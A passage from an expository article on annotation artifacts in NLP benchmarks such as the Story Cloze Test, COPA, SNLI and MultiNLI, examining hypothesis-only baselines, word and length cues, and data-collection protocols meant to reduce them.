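Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much a program gained from reading the story. They trained a language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is, on about 100,000 of the five-sentence stories. Choosing the ending that was more probable after the story gave only 55%. A long or unusual sentence is improbable whatever comes before it, so they divided by the probability of the ending on its own:

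score = p(ending | story) / p(ending)

Suppose the sentence about buyer's remorse has a probability of one in a trillion after Kathy's story and one in a quadrillion without it, and "Kathy hated buying shoes" has probabilities of one in 100 billion and one in a trillion. After the story, the wrong ending is more probable than the right one, but the story multiplies the wrong ending's probability by only 10 and the right ending's by 1,000. The logarithm of each factor is the pointwise mutual information between the story and that ending.

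With this score, the language model got 67.7%, below the 72.4% that the style classifier achieved without reading the story. Adding the language model's probabilities to the style features gave 75.2%, the best published result on the test at the time. Using the story therefore added only 2.8 points to the result from style alone. The two methods must often have been right about the same items, so the story could matter in more than 2.8% of them.

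Srinivasan and colleagues found that their network scored 72.6% from the endings alone, 76.5% when it also received the story's fourth and last sentence, but only 71.6% when it received the whole story. The drop is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the test. They were not sure why it happened, but one explanation they suggested is that the workers concentrated on the fourth sentence when they wrote their endings, so the first three added mostly noise.

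Models soon scored well above the best results achieved using only the endings. The slides *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) report 86.5% on the same test for OpenAI's first GPT model. A score that high is hard to explain by the known cues alone, but the test is no longer a clean measure of story understanding.

### Did the task change the writers' state of mind?

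Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different mental state, which affects their style. They support this mainly by pointing to similarities between wrong endings and deceptive writing. Earlier studies had found that sentence length helps separate deceptive from truthful text, and that deceptive text has fewer pronouns and more negative words. Truthful text tends to be more descriptive, which fits the greater use of adjectives in right endings. Other research had found that lying is mentally demanding, and inventing a senseless ending might strain workers in a similar way.

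They do not claim that writing a wrong ending is the same as deceiving someone. A worker who writes one on request isn't trying to fool anyone. They write that the comparison needs further investigation, and a poster by Schwartz and colleagues lists it as an open question. The researchers had only the finished sentences, with no record of how long the workers took, how hard they found each ending or what they were thinking. Some deception researchers have recorded people's typing as they wrote, and a similar record would have allowed a more direct test here.

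Several of the differences also have simpler explanations. In an item that Sharma and colleagues reproduce, Ramona is unhappy in her job and arranges an interview for another. The right ending is "She was offered the new job at a higher salary", and the wrong one is "Ramona had no reason to want to change jobs anymore". The right ending follows from the previous sentence, so "she" is enough, but a writer may find it natural to repeat the name when the ending breaks with that sentence. This alone could produce more names and fewer pronouns in wrong endings, with no change in the writer's mental state.

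The negative words may also come from the task. An easy way to write a wrong ending for a happy story is to reverse a feeling in it. In one story, Karen and her new roommate enjoy a concert together. The right ending has them become good friends, and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate". Since most of these stories are about pleasant or ordinary events, reversals will tend to add dislike and disappointment.

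The raters may also have contributed to the difference in style. Only 28% of the pairs passed their checks, and nobody compared the style of the endings that were kept with that of the rejected ones. If plain, blunt wrong endings were more likely to pass, the filter would have made the difference larger than it was in what the workers originally wrote.

The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was mental strain, the logic of breaking off a story, haste or the selection of items. The resemblance to deception is suggestive, but I would expect much of it even if the workers' state of mind had stayed the same.

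### A test with stricter instructions

For contrast, Schwartz and colleagues looked at COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of reasoning about cause and effect. In one item, the premise is "I put my plate in the sink", and the test-taker must choose the more plausible cause from "I finished eating" and "I skipped dinner". Schwartz and colleagues report that COPA's writers were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. These rules remove some of the variation that gave away endings in the Story Cloze Test, such as opening a wrong ending with a name.

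Their style classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They concluded that simple instructions may help, but noted that COPA has only 1,000 items, compared with 3,742 in the Story Cloze Test. A classifier trained on fewer examples may miss real cues. If they tested it on COPA's 500 test questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so 53.2% is consistent with either no stylistic leak or a modest one.

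The two tests differ in other ways that could matter as much as the instructions. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) say in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* that the researchers who created COPA wrote its questions, although Schwartz and colleagues call the writers annotators. Two people then answered every question, and the researchers replaced the 26 on which the two disagreed. Roemmele and Gordon (2024) explain in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* that the less plausible alternative should be related to the premise in meaning or time but have no obvious causal link to it, and that this made it particularly hard to write. A crowdworker writing a wrong story ending had an easier task and could, for example, make Karen hate her roommate.

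COPA also has cues of its own. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, a much stronger language model, averaged 59.6% when trained on the alternatives without the premises. One cue is the word "the", which appears in only one of the two alternatives in 85 of the 500 training questions. That alternative is wrong 61% of the time. Banning names and slang would not remove this kind of cue. To measure the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to give similar writers the same task with different instructions, as some later did.

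## Which words and lengths reveal the label in inference data?

Crowdworkers for SNLI and MultiNLI wrote three kinds of sentence rather than two, and each kind has a vocabulary of its own. Gururangan and colleagues measured how much this reveals by training fastText, the simple word-counting classifier, on the hypotheses without their premises:

| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | fastText on hypotheses alone |
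|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

MultiNLI's matched test set takes its premises from the same genres as the training data, and its mismatched set takes them from other genres. The classifier's accuracy was only 1.6 points lower on the mismatched set, so most of what it had learned must apply across genres. MultiNLI still reveals the label much less than SNLI does. The classifier beats always guessing the most common label by 17 to 19 points on MultiNLI, compared with 33 on SNLI.

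### Three vocabularies

Gururangan and colleagues traced words with a high PMI to a handful of writing habits, including those in the bamboo item:

| Label | What workers seem to have done | Words that resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replaced a specific word with a general one | animal, instrument, outdoors |
| Entailment | Replaced an exact number with a vague one | some, at least, various |
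| Neutral | Added a description or a superlative | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite |
| Neutral | Added a cause or purpose | because |
| Contradiction | Denied what the premise says | nobody, no, never, nothing |
| Contradiction | Named a state that rules the premise out | sleeping, naked |

These strategies are all quick and safe. If the premise mentions a guitar, a sentence about an "instrument" can hardly be wrong. A photo caption rarely settles whether a man is tall or why he is running, so adding either detail makes a sentence neutral. Saying that a person is asleep contradicts a caption that describes them doing something else.

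Some cues depend on the source of the premises. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the Flickr photos show dogs. "Outdoors" also suits photo captions, but it appears in the example in the SNLI workers' instructions, which may have primed them. In MultiNLI, the words most closely associated with entailment are "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various", which would fit almost any text.

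None of these words is common. In SNLI, each of the five words most closely associated with contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictions, and in MultiNLI the highest figure is 7.6%. "Because" occurs in 4.1% of MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses.

Poliak and colleagues used a more direct measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

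In one count of SNLI hypotheses, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "tall" occurred 44 times, 93% of them in neutral hypotheses. The list of ten contradiction words includes three about sleep ("sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps") and four that deny that someone or something is present ("Nobody", "alone", "no", "empty"). The neutral list includes "competition", "birthday", "win" and "trip", which suggests that workers often invented an occasion for the photo.

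### Length and borrowed words

Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long, as one would expect if workers wrote them by adding information. Gururangan and colleagues found a median length of 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Entailments tend to be short, and 60% have 7 tokens or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments, compared with the third expected by chance. Length reveals less about the label in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres vary so much.

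Workers may have written many of the short entailments simply by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain no word that is missing from the premise, while only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones do. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis of this kind is an entailment about 96% of the time:

8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.96

This applies to only about 3% of the items. A hypothesis-only classifier can't use this cue, because finding it requires comparing the two sentences.

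### Did writing to a label cause the cues?

If these cues arise because people write sentences to fit a label, they should be weaker in datasets where people only judged existing sentences. Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets allow a rough test. The last column gives the classifier's gain, in percentage points, over always choosing the most common label.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis-only classifier | Gain |
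|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elicited** | | | | |
| SNLI | Crowdworkers writing to a label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 35 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Crowdworkers writing to a label | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20 |
| **Judged** | | | | |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% | 7 |
| JOCI | Programs that generate likely facts | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5 |
| Add-one RTE | Existing sentences with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
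| SICK | Existing sentences changed by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| **Recast** | | | | |
| SPR | Templates filled in by a program | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21 |
| FN+ | Existing sentences with a word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% | 4 |
| DPR | Existing sentences with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Both elicited datasets leak the label far more than any judged dataset except SPR, which leaks it in a different way. SPR's hypotheses state properties of the people and things in a sentence, and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could do the same, so the classifier was using a fact about the world rather than a writer's habit.

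In FN+, bad grammar reveals the label. A program made false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that crowdworkers had judged different in meaning, which could turn "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand and found that 88% of those the classifier correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled not entailed.

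Poliak and colleagues were cautious and saw no general trend related to how the datasets were built. Only two of their ten datasets were elicited, SNLI and MultiNLI, and MultiNLI copied SNLI's procedure. Those two are also by far the largest, which gives a classifier more to learn from.

*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) compares SNLI with SICK, which draws on the same collection of Flickr captions and shares nearly all of its vocabulary. People wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-made rules produced SICK's. A classifier that used only single words scored 63.3% on SNLI's hypotheses. On SICK's, it scored 56.7%, exactly the share of the most common label. Tsuchiya suggests that the way the sentences were composed may explain the difference, since the subject matter is so similar.

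The SICK result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Neutral items make up 56.7% of its test set and contradictions only 14.6%, so a single word could change the prediction from neutral to contradiction only if it were nearly four times as common in contradictions as in neutral hypotheses. Tsuchiya's classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 items, so moderately informative words could have gone unnoticed. It was also trained on only 4,500 pairs, compared with about 550,000 for SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation was among the features that predicted SICK's labels well.

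MPE is a better control because no label dominates it. Its hypotheses also come from captions of Flickr photos, but the caption writers were describing a picture with no label in mind. Of the 30 label-linked words that Poliak and colleagues list for MPE, all but two appear under any one label at most 67% of the time. For the 30 SNLI words, the lowest figure is 81%. This supports the idea that SNLI's cues come from writing hypotheses to fit a label, not from describing photos.

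*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that hypotheses written by language models also reveal their labels. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 88% of those written by GPT-4. Crowdworkers' haste and low pay can't be the whole explanation if a language model produces the same cues even more consistently. However, GPT-4 may have learned some of these habits from SNLI, which had been public for years.

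### Easy and Hard items

To investigate whether models use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. An item is Easy if fastText labelled its hypothesis correctly without the premise, and Hard if it did not. They then trained three of the best models of the time, all neural networks that predate BERT, on the full training data and scored them on each part.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
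|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and owed most of their success to Easy items. The second conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because Easy items account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers on SNLI but also make up 67% of the test. The gap of about 21 points between Easy and Hard items is more serious evidence.

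Even so, the models must have compared the sentences much of the time. A program that used exactly the same cues as fastText would score 100% on Easy items and 0% on Hard ones, because the Hard items are those fastText labeled incorrectly. DIIN got 72.7% of the Hard items right, so it usually didn't follow those cues when they were misleading.

The gap may also have causes unrelated to cues. One possible cause is faulty labels, which are concentrated among the Hard items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a hypothesis-only classifier guesses the true label 70% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two labels. It will match the faulty label on only 15% of those 50 items.

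| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled items | 665 | 285 |
| Wrongly labelled items | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| Score of a perfect reader | 98.9% | 87.0% |

In this example, the classifier scores 67% overall, as fastText did on SNLI. A reader who always judged the two sentences correctly and never used a cue would still show a gap of 12 points. The 5% error rate is an assumption, but a small share of bad labels is enough to produce a large gap.

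Disputed labels can have the same effect as wrong ones. *MERGE* (2025) examined the 30 items from SNLI and MultiNLI that every model in its study got wrong, and found that people had disagreed strongly about the labels of 66% of them. In the premise of one item, a man and a lady "sign copies of books for people", and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they have written. But the books in the premise may not be novels or recent, so neutral is at least as defensible.

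Easy and Hard items also differ in how well word overlap predicts the label. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) ranked the hypotheses for each premise by how much of its wording they shared, and labelled the closest one entailment and the most distant one contradiction. This method was right on 39.1% of a sample of Easy items and 44.6% of a sample of Hard ones. Hard items may therefore have fewer cues in the hypothesis but more in the overlap between the sentences. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that Hard items might still contain artifacts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

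### Taking the premise away from a trained model

Tsuchiya tested reliance more directly by training two neural networks on complete SNLI items, then replacing every word of the test premises with an unknown-word symbol. Here, items are Easy if his own single-word classifier got them right and Hard if it got them wrong.

| Network | Easy, with premise | Hard, with premise | Easy, premise blanked | Hard, premise blanked |
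|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 87.8% | 57.8% | 66.0% | 33.7% |
| Sequential | 90.1% | 65.6% | 56.7% | 34.7% |

Always answering "entailment" would score about 37% on the Easy items, so both networks had learned cues from the hypotheses, although their training hadn't forced them to. The premise still added 22 points for one network and 33 for the other, so Tsuchiya goes too far in concluding that on Easy items they worked as label predictors rather than as inference models. The networks may also weigh the cues differently when they have both sentences than when they have only the hypothesis.

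In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took items that a hypothesis-only model labelled correctly and edited each premise so that a different label became correct. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer, but RoBERTa used the new context and overrode the cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets, but found that models trained on complete items may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

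### Newer models

The gap between Easy and Hard items has narrowed since 2018, though the scores below are only roughly comparable. Ignatev and colleagues used samples of 276 Easy and 285 Hard items from SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, split MultiNLI's matched development set into Easy and Hard items themselves, using a logistic regression that scored 54.3% on the hypotheses alone.

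| Model | Data | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN | SNLI | 93.4% | 72.7% | 20.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained for NLI | SNLI, samples | 98.9% | 83.1% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | SNLI, samples | 96.3% | 85.6% | 10.7 |
| DIIN | MultiNLI | 87.6% | 64.1% | 23.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | MultiNLI | 93.6% | 87.4% | 6.2 |

GPT-4o's gap was largest on neutral items (94.3% versus 74.3%) and much smaller on contradictions (98.9% versus 92.1%). Disputed labels might explain part of this, as with the signed novels. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there seem to be no published scores on the SNLI split for the leading models of 2026.

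Newer models may also have been trained on old test items. *MorphNLI* (2025) considers it likely that SNLI leaked into GPT-4o's training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote two sets of hypotheses. For the first set, they were given MultiNLI's instructions and examples from the dataset. For the second, they were told to avoid the best-known cues. Negation words appear in 39% of the contradictions in the first set and none of those in the second. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the first set and 41.9% on the second.

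Eight language models scored 98% to 100% on the items in MultiNLI's style and 93% to 98% on the cue-free ones. Each model scored one to five points lower without the cues, so these models can draw such inferences without them.

The models do use the cues when better information is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from both sentences, which would reduce the bamboo contradiction from SNLI to "A is not taking for any of her" but leave the hint given by "not". On the items in MultiNLI's style, the models kept 50% to 75% of their lead over chance, compared with 37% to 57% on the cue-free items. When only the nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the order reversed for all seven models tested, with 42% to 59% of the lead kept on the items with cues and 62% to 74% on those without.

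The two sets differ in more than their cues, since the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Volunteers also labelled the items, usually with one annotator per item, and the researchers kept only those where every label matched the intended one. That removed many ambiguous items, which could partly explain why the models did so well without cues.

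## Why do workers leave these cues, and can the writing task prevent them?

Workers may copy the examples in their instructions, or take shortcuts to finish sooner. A few people also tend to write most of a dataset, so their habits can become patterns in the data. Researchers have directly tested only copying, in a small experiment that varied what the writers saw. The evidence for shortcuts is correlational, and the evidence for prolific writers comes from how models perform when trained on some writers' answers and tested on others'.

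### Copying the examples

Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example in SNLI's instructions, about two dogs in a field, contains several of the habits they found across the whole corpus:

| Label | Sentence in the instructions | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors | Turns the dogs into "animals" and the field into "outdoors", and drops the number |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick | Adds a purpose |
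| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch | Swaps in another place and activity |

In SNLI, "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and "couch" became a sign of contradiction. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* examines one third of SNLI's training data, in which "couch" occurs 477 times and 81% of the hypotheses that contain it are contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they inferred this from the finished sentences. No comparison group saw a different example, and workers could have thought of a couch on their own, since it is an obvious place to put dogs that are not in a field.

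Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 crowdsourced benchmarks, most of them question-answering tests. For each one, they found the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the collected items. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the collected items. In Quoref, a reading test, questions with wording such as "What is the name" made up 36% of the examples and 57% of the training questions.

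A shared pattern could also come from the task itself, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions:

| Task | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events (MC-TACO) | "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Who or what a text refers to (Quoref) | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

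The students also used more varied wording without the examples, with 10 and 9 different patterns instead of 4 and 5. This is good evidence that writers copy the examples, although the sample is small and the students were not crowdworkers. The 38% for "how long" suggests that the task accounts for some of the pattern too.

However, these patterns are in the questions, and opening a question with "What is the name" does not reveal which answer is right. SNLI's example could do more damage because it paired each way of writing with a label, so a worker who imitated it would reproduce the pairing as well as the words.

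### Saving effort

Gururangan and colleagues also suggested that workers adopt rules of thumb to write hypotheses quickly. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, went further and recorded people as they wrote. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 four-option questions about Wikipedia passages and logged their working time and keystrokes. From these logs and the finished questions, they calculated several signs of low effort:

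- little time spent or little text typed
- writing the right answer before the wrong ones
- taking the answer from the passage's first or last sentence
- reusing the same wording in question after question
- copying from the passage

As a check on these signs, 49 of the workers attempted puzzles that psychologists use to measure how readily people settle for a quick, intuitive answer. Several signs correlated moderately with the results, and a combination of all the signs correlated most strongly.

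Workers who showed more of these signs tended to write questions that a model could answer from incomplete information, such as the question and options without the passage. The relationship was moderate for several signs but weak for time and effort, which counts somewhat against the simplest theory, that hurried workers leave the cues. The habit of writing the right answer first, for example, may reflect how a person composes a question more than how fast they work.

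Nobody assigned workers to hurry or to take their time, so people who take shortcuts may also differ in skill or in how well they understood the task. Malaviya and colleagues looked for conditions that bring out shortcuts, such as long passages or fatigue after many questions, and found no clear link. They did not test the options alone, so their results are only indirect evidence about stylistic cues.

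### A few prolific writers

Crowdsourced datasets often have few writers for their size, and the busiest of them write a large share. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that record who wrote each item. If writers have habits that are related to the labels, a model should do better when it knows who wrote an item. They tested this by adding the writer's identifier to the text that BERT received:

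| Dataset | Writers | Items | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain for CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two are statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the writer. It did well with CommonsenseQA's five most prolific writers and the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but poorly with MultiNLI's writers.

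Geva and colleagues then trained BERT without the items that five less active writers had written and tested it on those items. They did this for five such groups on OpenBookQA, and each time accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random items. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, accuracy was lower for some groups and higher for others.

A drop in accuracy could just mean that the new writers' items were harder. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out the items of each dataset's five most prolific writers, one writer at a time, and then moved 10% to 30% of those items into the training data. If the items were only harder, a few examples should not help much. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so on those two datasets BERT was learning something specific to each writer.

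MultiNLI's labels are easy to predict from the hypotheses alone. If BERT can hardly recognise the writers who contributed most and gains little from seeing their work, cues such as "never" must be habits that hundreds of people share. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items. This would expose a model's reliance on personal habits, but shared habits would still appear in both sets.

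Professional annotators leave these cues too. For *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) employed 19 professional annotators, gave them regular feedback, and discouraged systematic patterns such as making entailments shorter than contradictions. The annotators wrote one set of hypotheses using MultiNLI's procedure, with a blank box for each label. A classifier given these hypotheses without their premises scored 57.9%, compared with 56.8% for a MultiNLI sample of the same size. Of the 255 hypotheses in this set that contained "never", 231 were contradictions. Because supervised professionals showed the same habits as crowdworkers, the blank box is a more likely cause than haste or poor pay.

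### Giving writers something to edit

Bowman and colleagues tested this by comparing the blank boxes with four other procedures. Each produced 8,500 training items with premises from Wikipedia. In the table, "hypotheses alone" is the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier that did not see the premises. To measure how useful the data was for other purposes, the researchers trained RoBERTa or another language model, XLNet, first on the new data and then on each of eight other language tasks. The last two columns show the average scores on those tasks.

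| What the annotators did | Hypotheses alone | Both sentences | Other tasks, RoBERTa | Other tasks, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in blank boxes | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Read a whole paragraph as the premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Wrote sentences that fit one premise but not a similar one (two labels) | 56.9% | 91.6% | 69.2 | 66.3 |
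| No training on NLI data | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

When annotators edited a copy of the premise instead of starting with a blank box, the hypothesis-only score fell by 17.5 points, to about seven points above chance for three labels. The score with both sentences fell by only 1.9 points, so the labels had not simply become unreliable. In one contradiction, the annotator changed "promote" to "demote" and cut the end of the sentence. An annotator who starts with a blank box can contradict almost anything with "never" or "not". Changing a word in a copied premise is probably as easy, and that word differs from item to item.

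The two-premise procedure has no neutral label, so the chance level for its 56.9% is 50%. The figure for a two-label sample of MultiNLI was 62.4%, which suggests that the procedure is a modest improvement.

Some of the reduction may be due to practice. The annotators used the procedures one after another, starting with the blank boxes, so they had received more feedback by the time they reached the others. Editing was also meant to save time but did not, since each prompt took three to four minutes under every procedure.

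All four alternatives made the data less useful for training on other tasks, although it was still better than no NLI data. Bowman and colleagues call this a genuine negative result and suggest that the freedom of a blank box encourages creativity that helps training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. The loss is consistent but small. For RoBERTa, roughly half of it comes from one task about what pronouns refer to, on which few of the models beat chance. With XLNet, the alternatives score only 0.4 to 1.4 points below the blank boxes.

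A benchmark's designer may not mind this loss, because a test set has to measure a skill rather than teach it. Bowman and colleagues say their changes may help with evaluation data, but they collected no test sets, so they did not show that a benchmark built by editing would measure inference better.

### Removing the writing

If writing to a label causes the cues, researchers could pair existing sentences and ask workers only to label them. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried two ways of finding pairs. The first searched news articles or Wikipedia for sentences similar to the premise. The second took English and foreign-language sentences that a program had matched for similar meaning, and machine-translated the foreign ones into English. Errors in the matching and translation produced pairs with various relationships. Labelling is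 cheaper than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many pairs.

The hypothesis-only results are easy to misread. The last two columns of this table give the accuracy of RoBERTa classifiers that saw only hypotheses, trained either on the dataset itself or on about 3,000 items from MultiNLI:

| Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on MultiNLI |
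|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, about news | 38.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Workers, about Wikipedia | 35.5% | 32.1% | 50.4% |
| Retrieved news sentences | 44.3% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| Retrieved Wikipedia sentences | 45.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% |
| Translated Wikipedia sentences | 40.5% | 32.4% | 36.2% |

The classifiers trained on retrieved or translated sentences never did better than guessing the most common label, but neither did the one trained on the workers' Wikipedia hypotheses. Those hypotheses did contain cues, since a classifier trained on MultiNLI labelled half of them correctly. The datasets were evidently too small for a reliable test, as Vania and colleagues warn. The last column is more informative, and shows that the cues in MultiNLI carry over to what these workers wrote but not to retrieved or translated sentences.

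Word overlap between the two sentences took the place of these cues. Vania and colleagues measured it as the share of a pair's distinct words that appear in both sentences. In the training data of retrieved news pairs, overlap averaged 47% for entailments and about 22% for the other labels, compared with 24% and 18% in pairs with hypotheses written by workers. As with the borrowed words in SNLI, a hypothesis-only test can't detect this cue.

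The new data was also worse for training. When RoBERTa trained on it before learning five other tasks, its average score on those tasks fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training first on the workers' own sentences changed the average by at most half a point. With BERT, all five datasets helped slightly. Vania and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers' writing was still the best source known for such data.

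In Social IQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, workers write the answers, but some of the distractors are right answers to a different question about the same situation. Suppose Ann trips over a cable and breaks a lamp. "Apologise to the owner" answers the question of what she will do next, and it can serve as a distractor when the question is why she tripped. Because a worker wrote it as a right answer, it should not show the habits of someone inventing a wrong one. If every answer served equally often as a right answer and as a distractor, a classifier that scored answers one at a time could not tell which were right. A program that compares the options might still find a clue, for example if two distractors described what happened afterwards and only the right answer gave a cause.

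### Telling workers what to avoid

Researchers can also look for cues while workers are still writing. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided crowdworkers into three groups, which wrote NLI items in five weekly rounds. One group followed the usual MultiNLI procedure. After each round, linguists examined the other two groups' sentences and changed the rules for the next round. One of those two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

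The linguists used PMI to find the words most closely associated with each label and banned five to seven more of them in every round. They also paid a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis without any of the premise's nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. For the premise "and she doesn't floss while driving", one worker wrote "The woman has an automated car". Another challenge was to use a word banned under a different label. Combined with the ban, this weakens the cue by making the word more common under labels where it was rare.

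Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the classifier received more training data, but it rose less in the two groups with linguists (p = 0.049). The difference was much clearer with a RoBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI (p < 0.001). The average association between words and labels rose over the rounds in the ordinary group and fell in the other two. The bans therefore reduced how much the hypotheses revealed about their labels, but the classifiers still beat chance on every group's hypotheses.

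The items also became harder. By the last round, a model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the ordinary group's items, 82% on those written with linguists' advice, and 84% on the chatroom group's. Yet training on the advised groups' data did not improve results on MultiNLI or on Adversarial NLI, a harder dataset described below. Advice raised the cost per item by 31%, and the chatroom nearly doubled that extra cost with no measurable benefit.

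### Training and feedback

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomised trial to test whether workers would avoid cues if they learned to write better questions. Workers wrote four-option questions about short passages under one of four procedures. The baseline group received only the task and its instructions. A second group also had to explain the reasoning behind each question. The other two groups had a tutorial and three practice rounds. After each round, workers got feedback on their questions and only some advanced. Experts graded the questions in one of these groups, and mostly other crowdworkers graded them in the other.

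Nangia and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on parts of the finished items. Chance is 25% in every column:

| Group | Passage and options | Question and options | Options alone | Rule based on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | 41.9% | 34.9% | 34.2% |
| Explanations | 57.9% | 38.3% | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Feedback from workers | 57.7% | 43.9% | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Feedback from experts | 52.0% | 42.8% | 35.7% | 34.3% |

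Expert feedback made the items much harder to answer without the question. Baseline workers often copied one or two words from the passage as an option, while workers who received expert feedback wrote options that averaged nine words and were usually paraphrased. The complete items also became harder, and on questions where all human judges agreed, the gap between people and RoBERTa grew from 7.0 to 13.9 points.

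But the answer-only score did not improve. In every group, right answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, and a rule based on length did about as well as the trained model. The feedback covered whether a question was clear, how closely one had to read the passage, how creative the question was and whether the wrong options were distracting, but it did not cover answer length. A writer can score highly on all four points and still put more detail into the right answer, perhaps because it has to be defensible.

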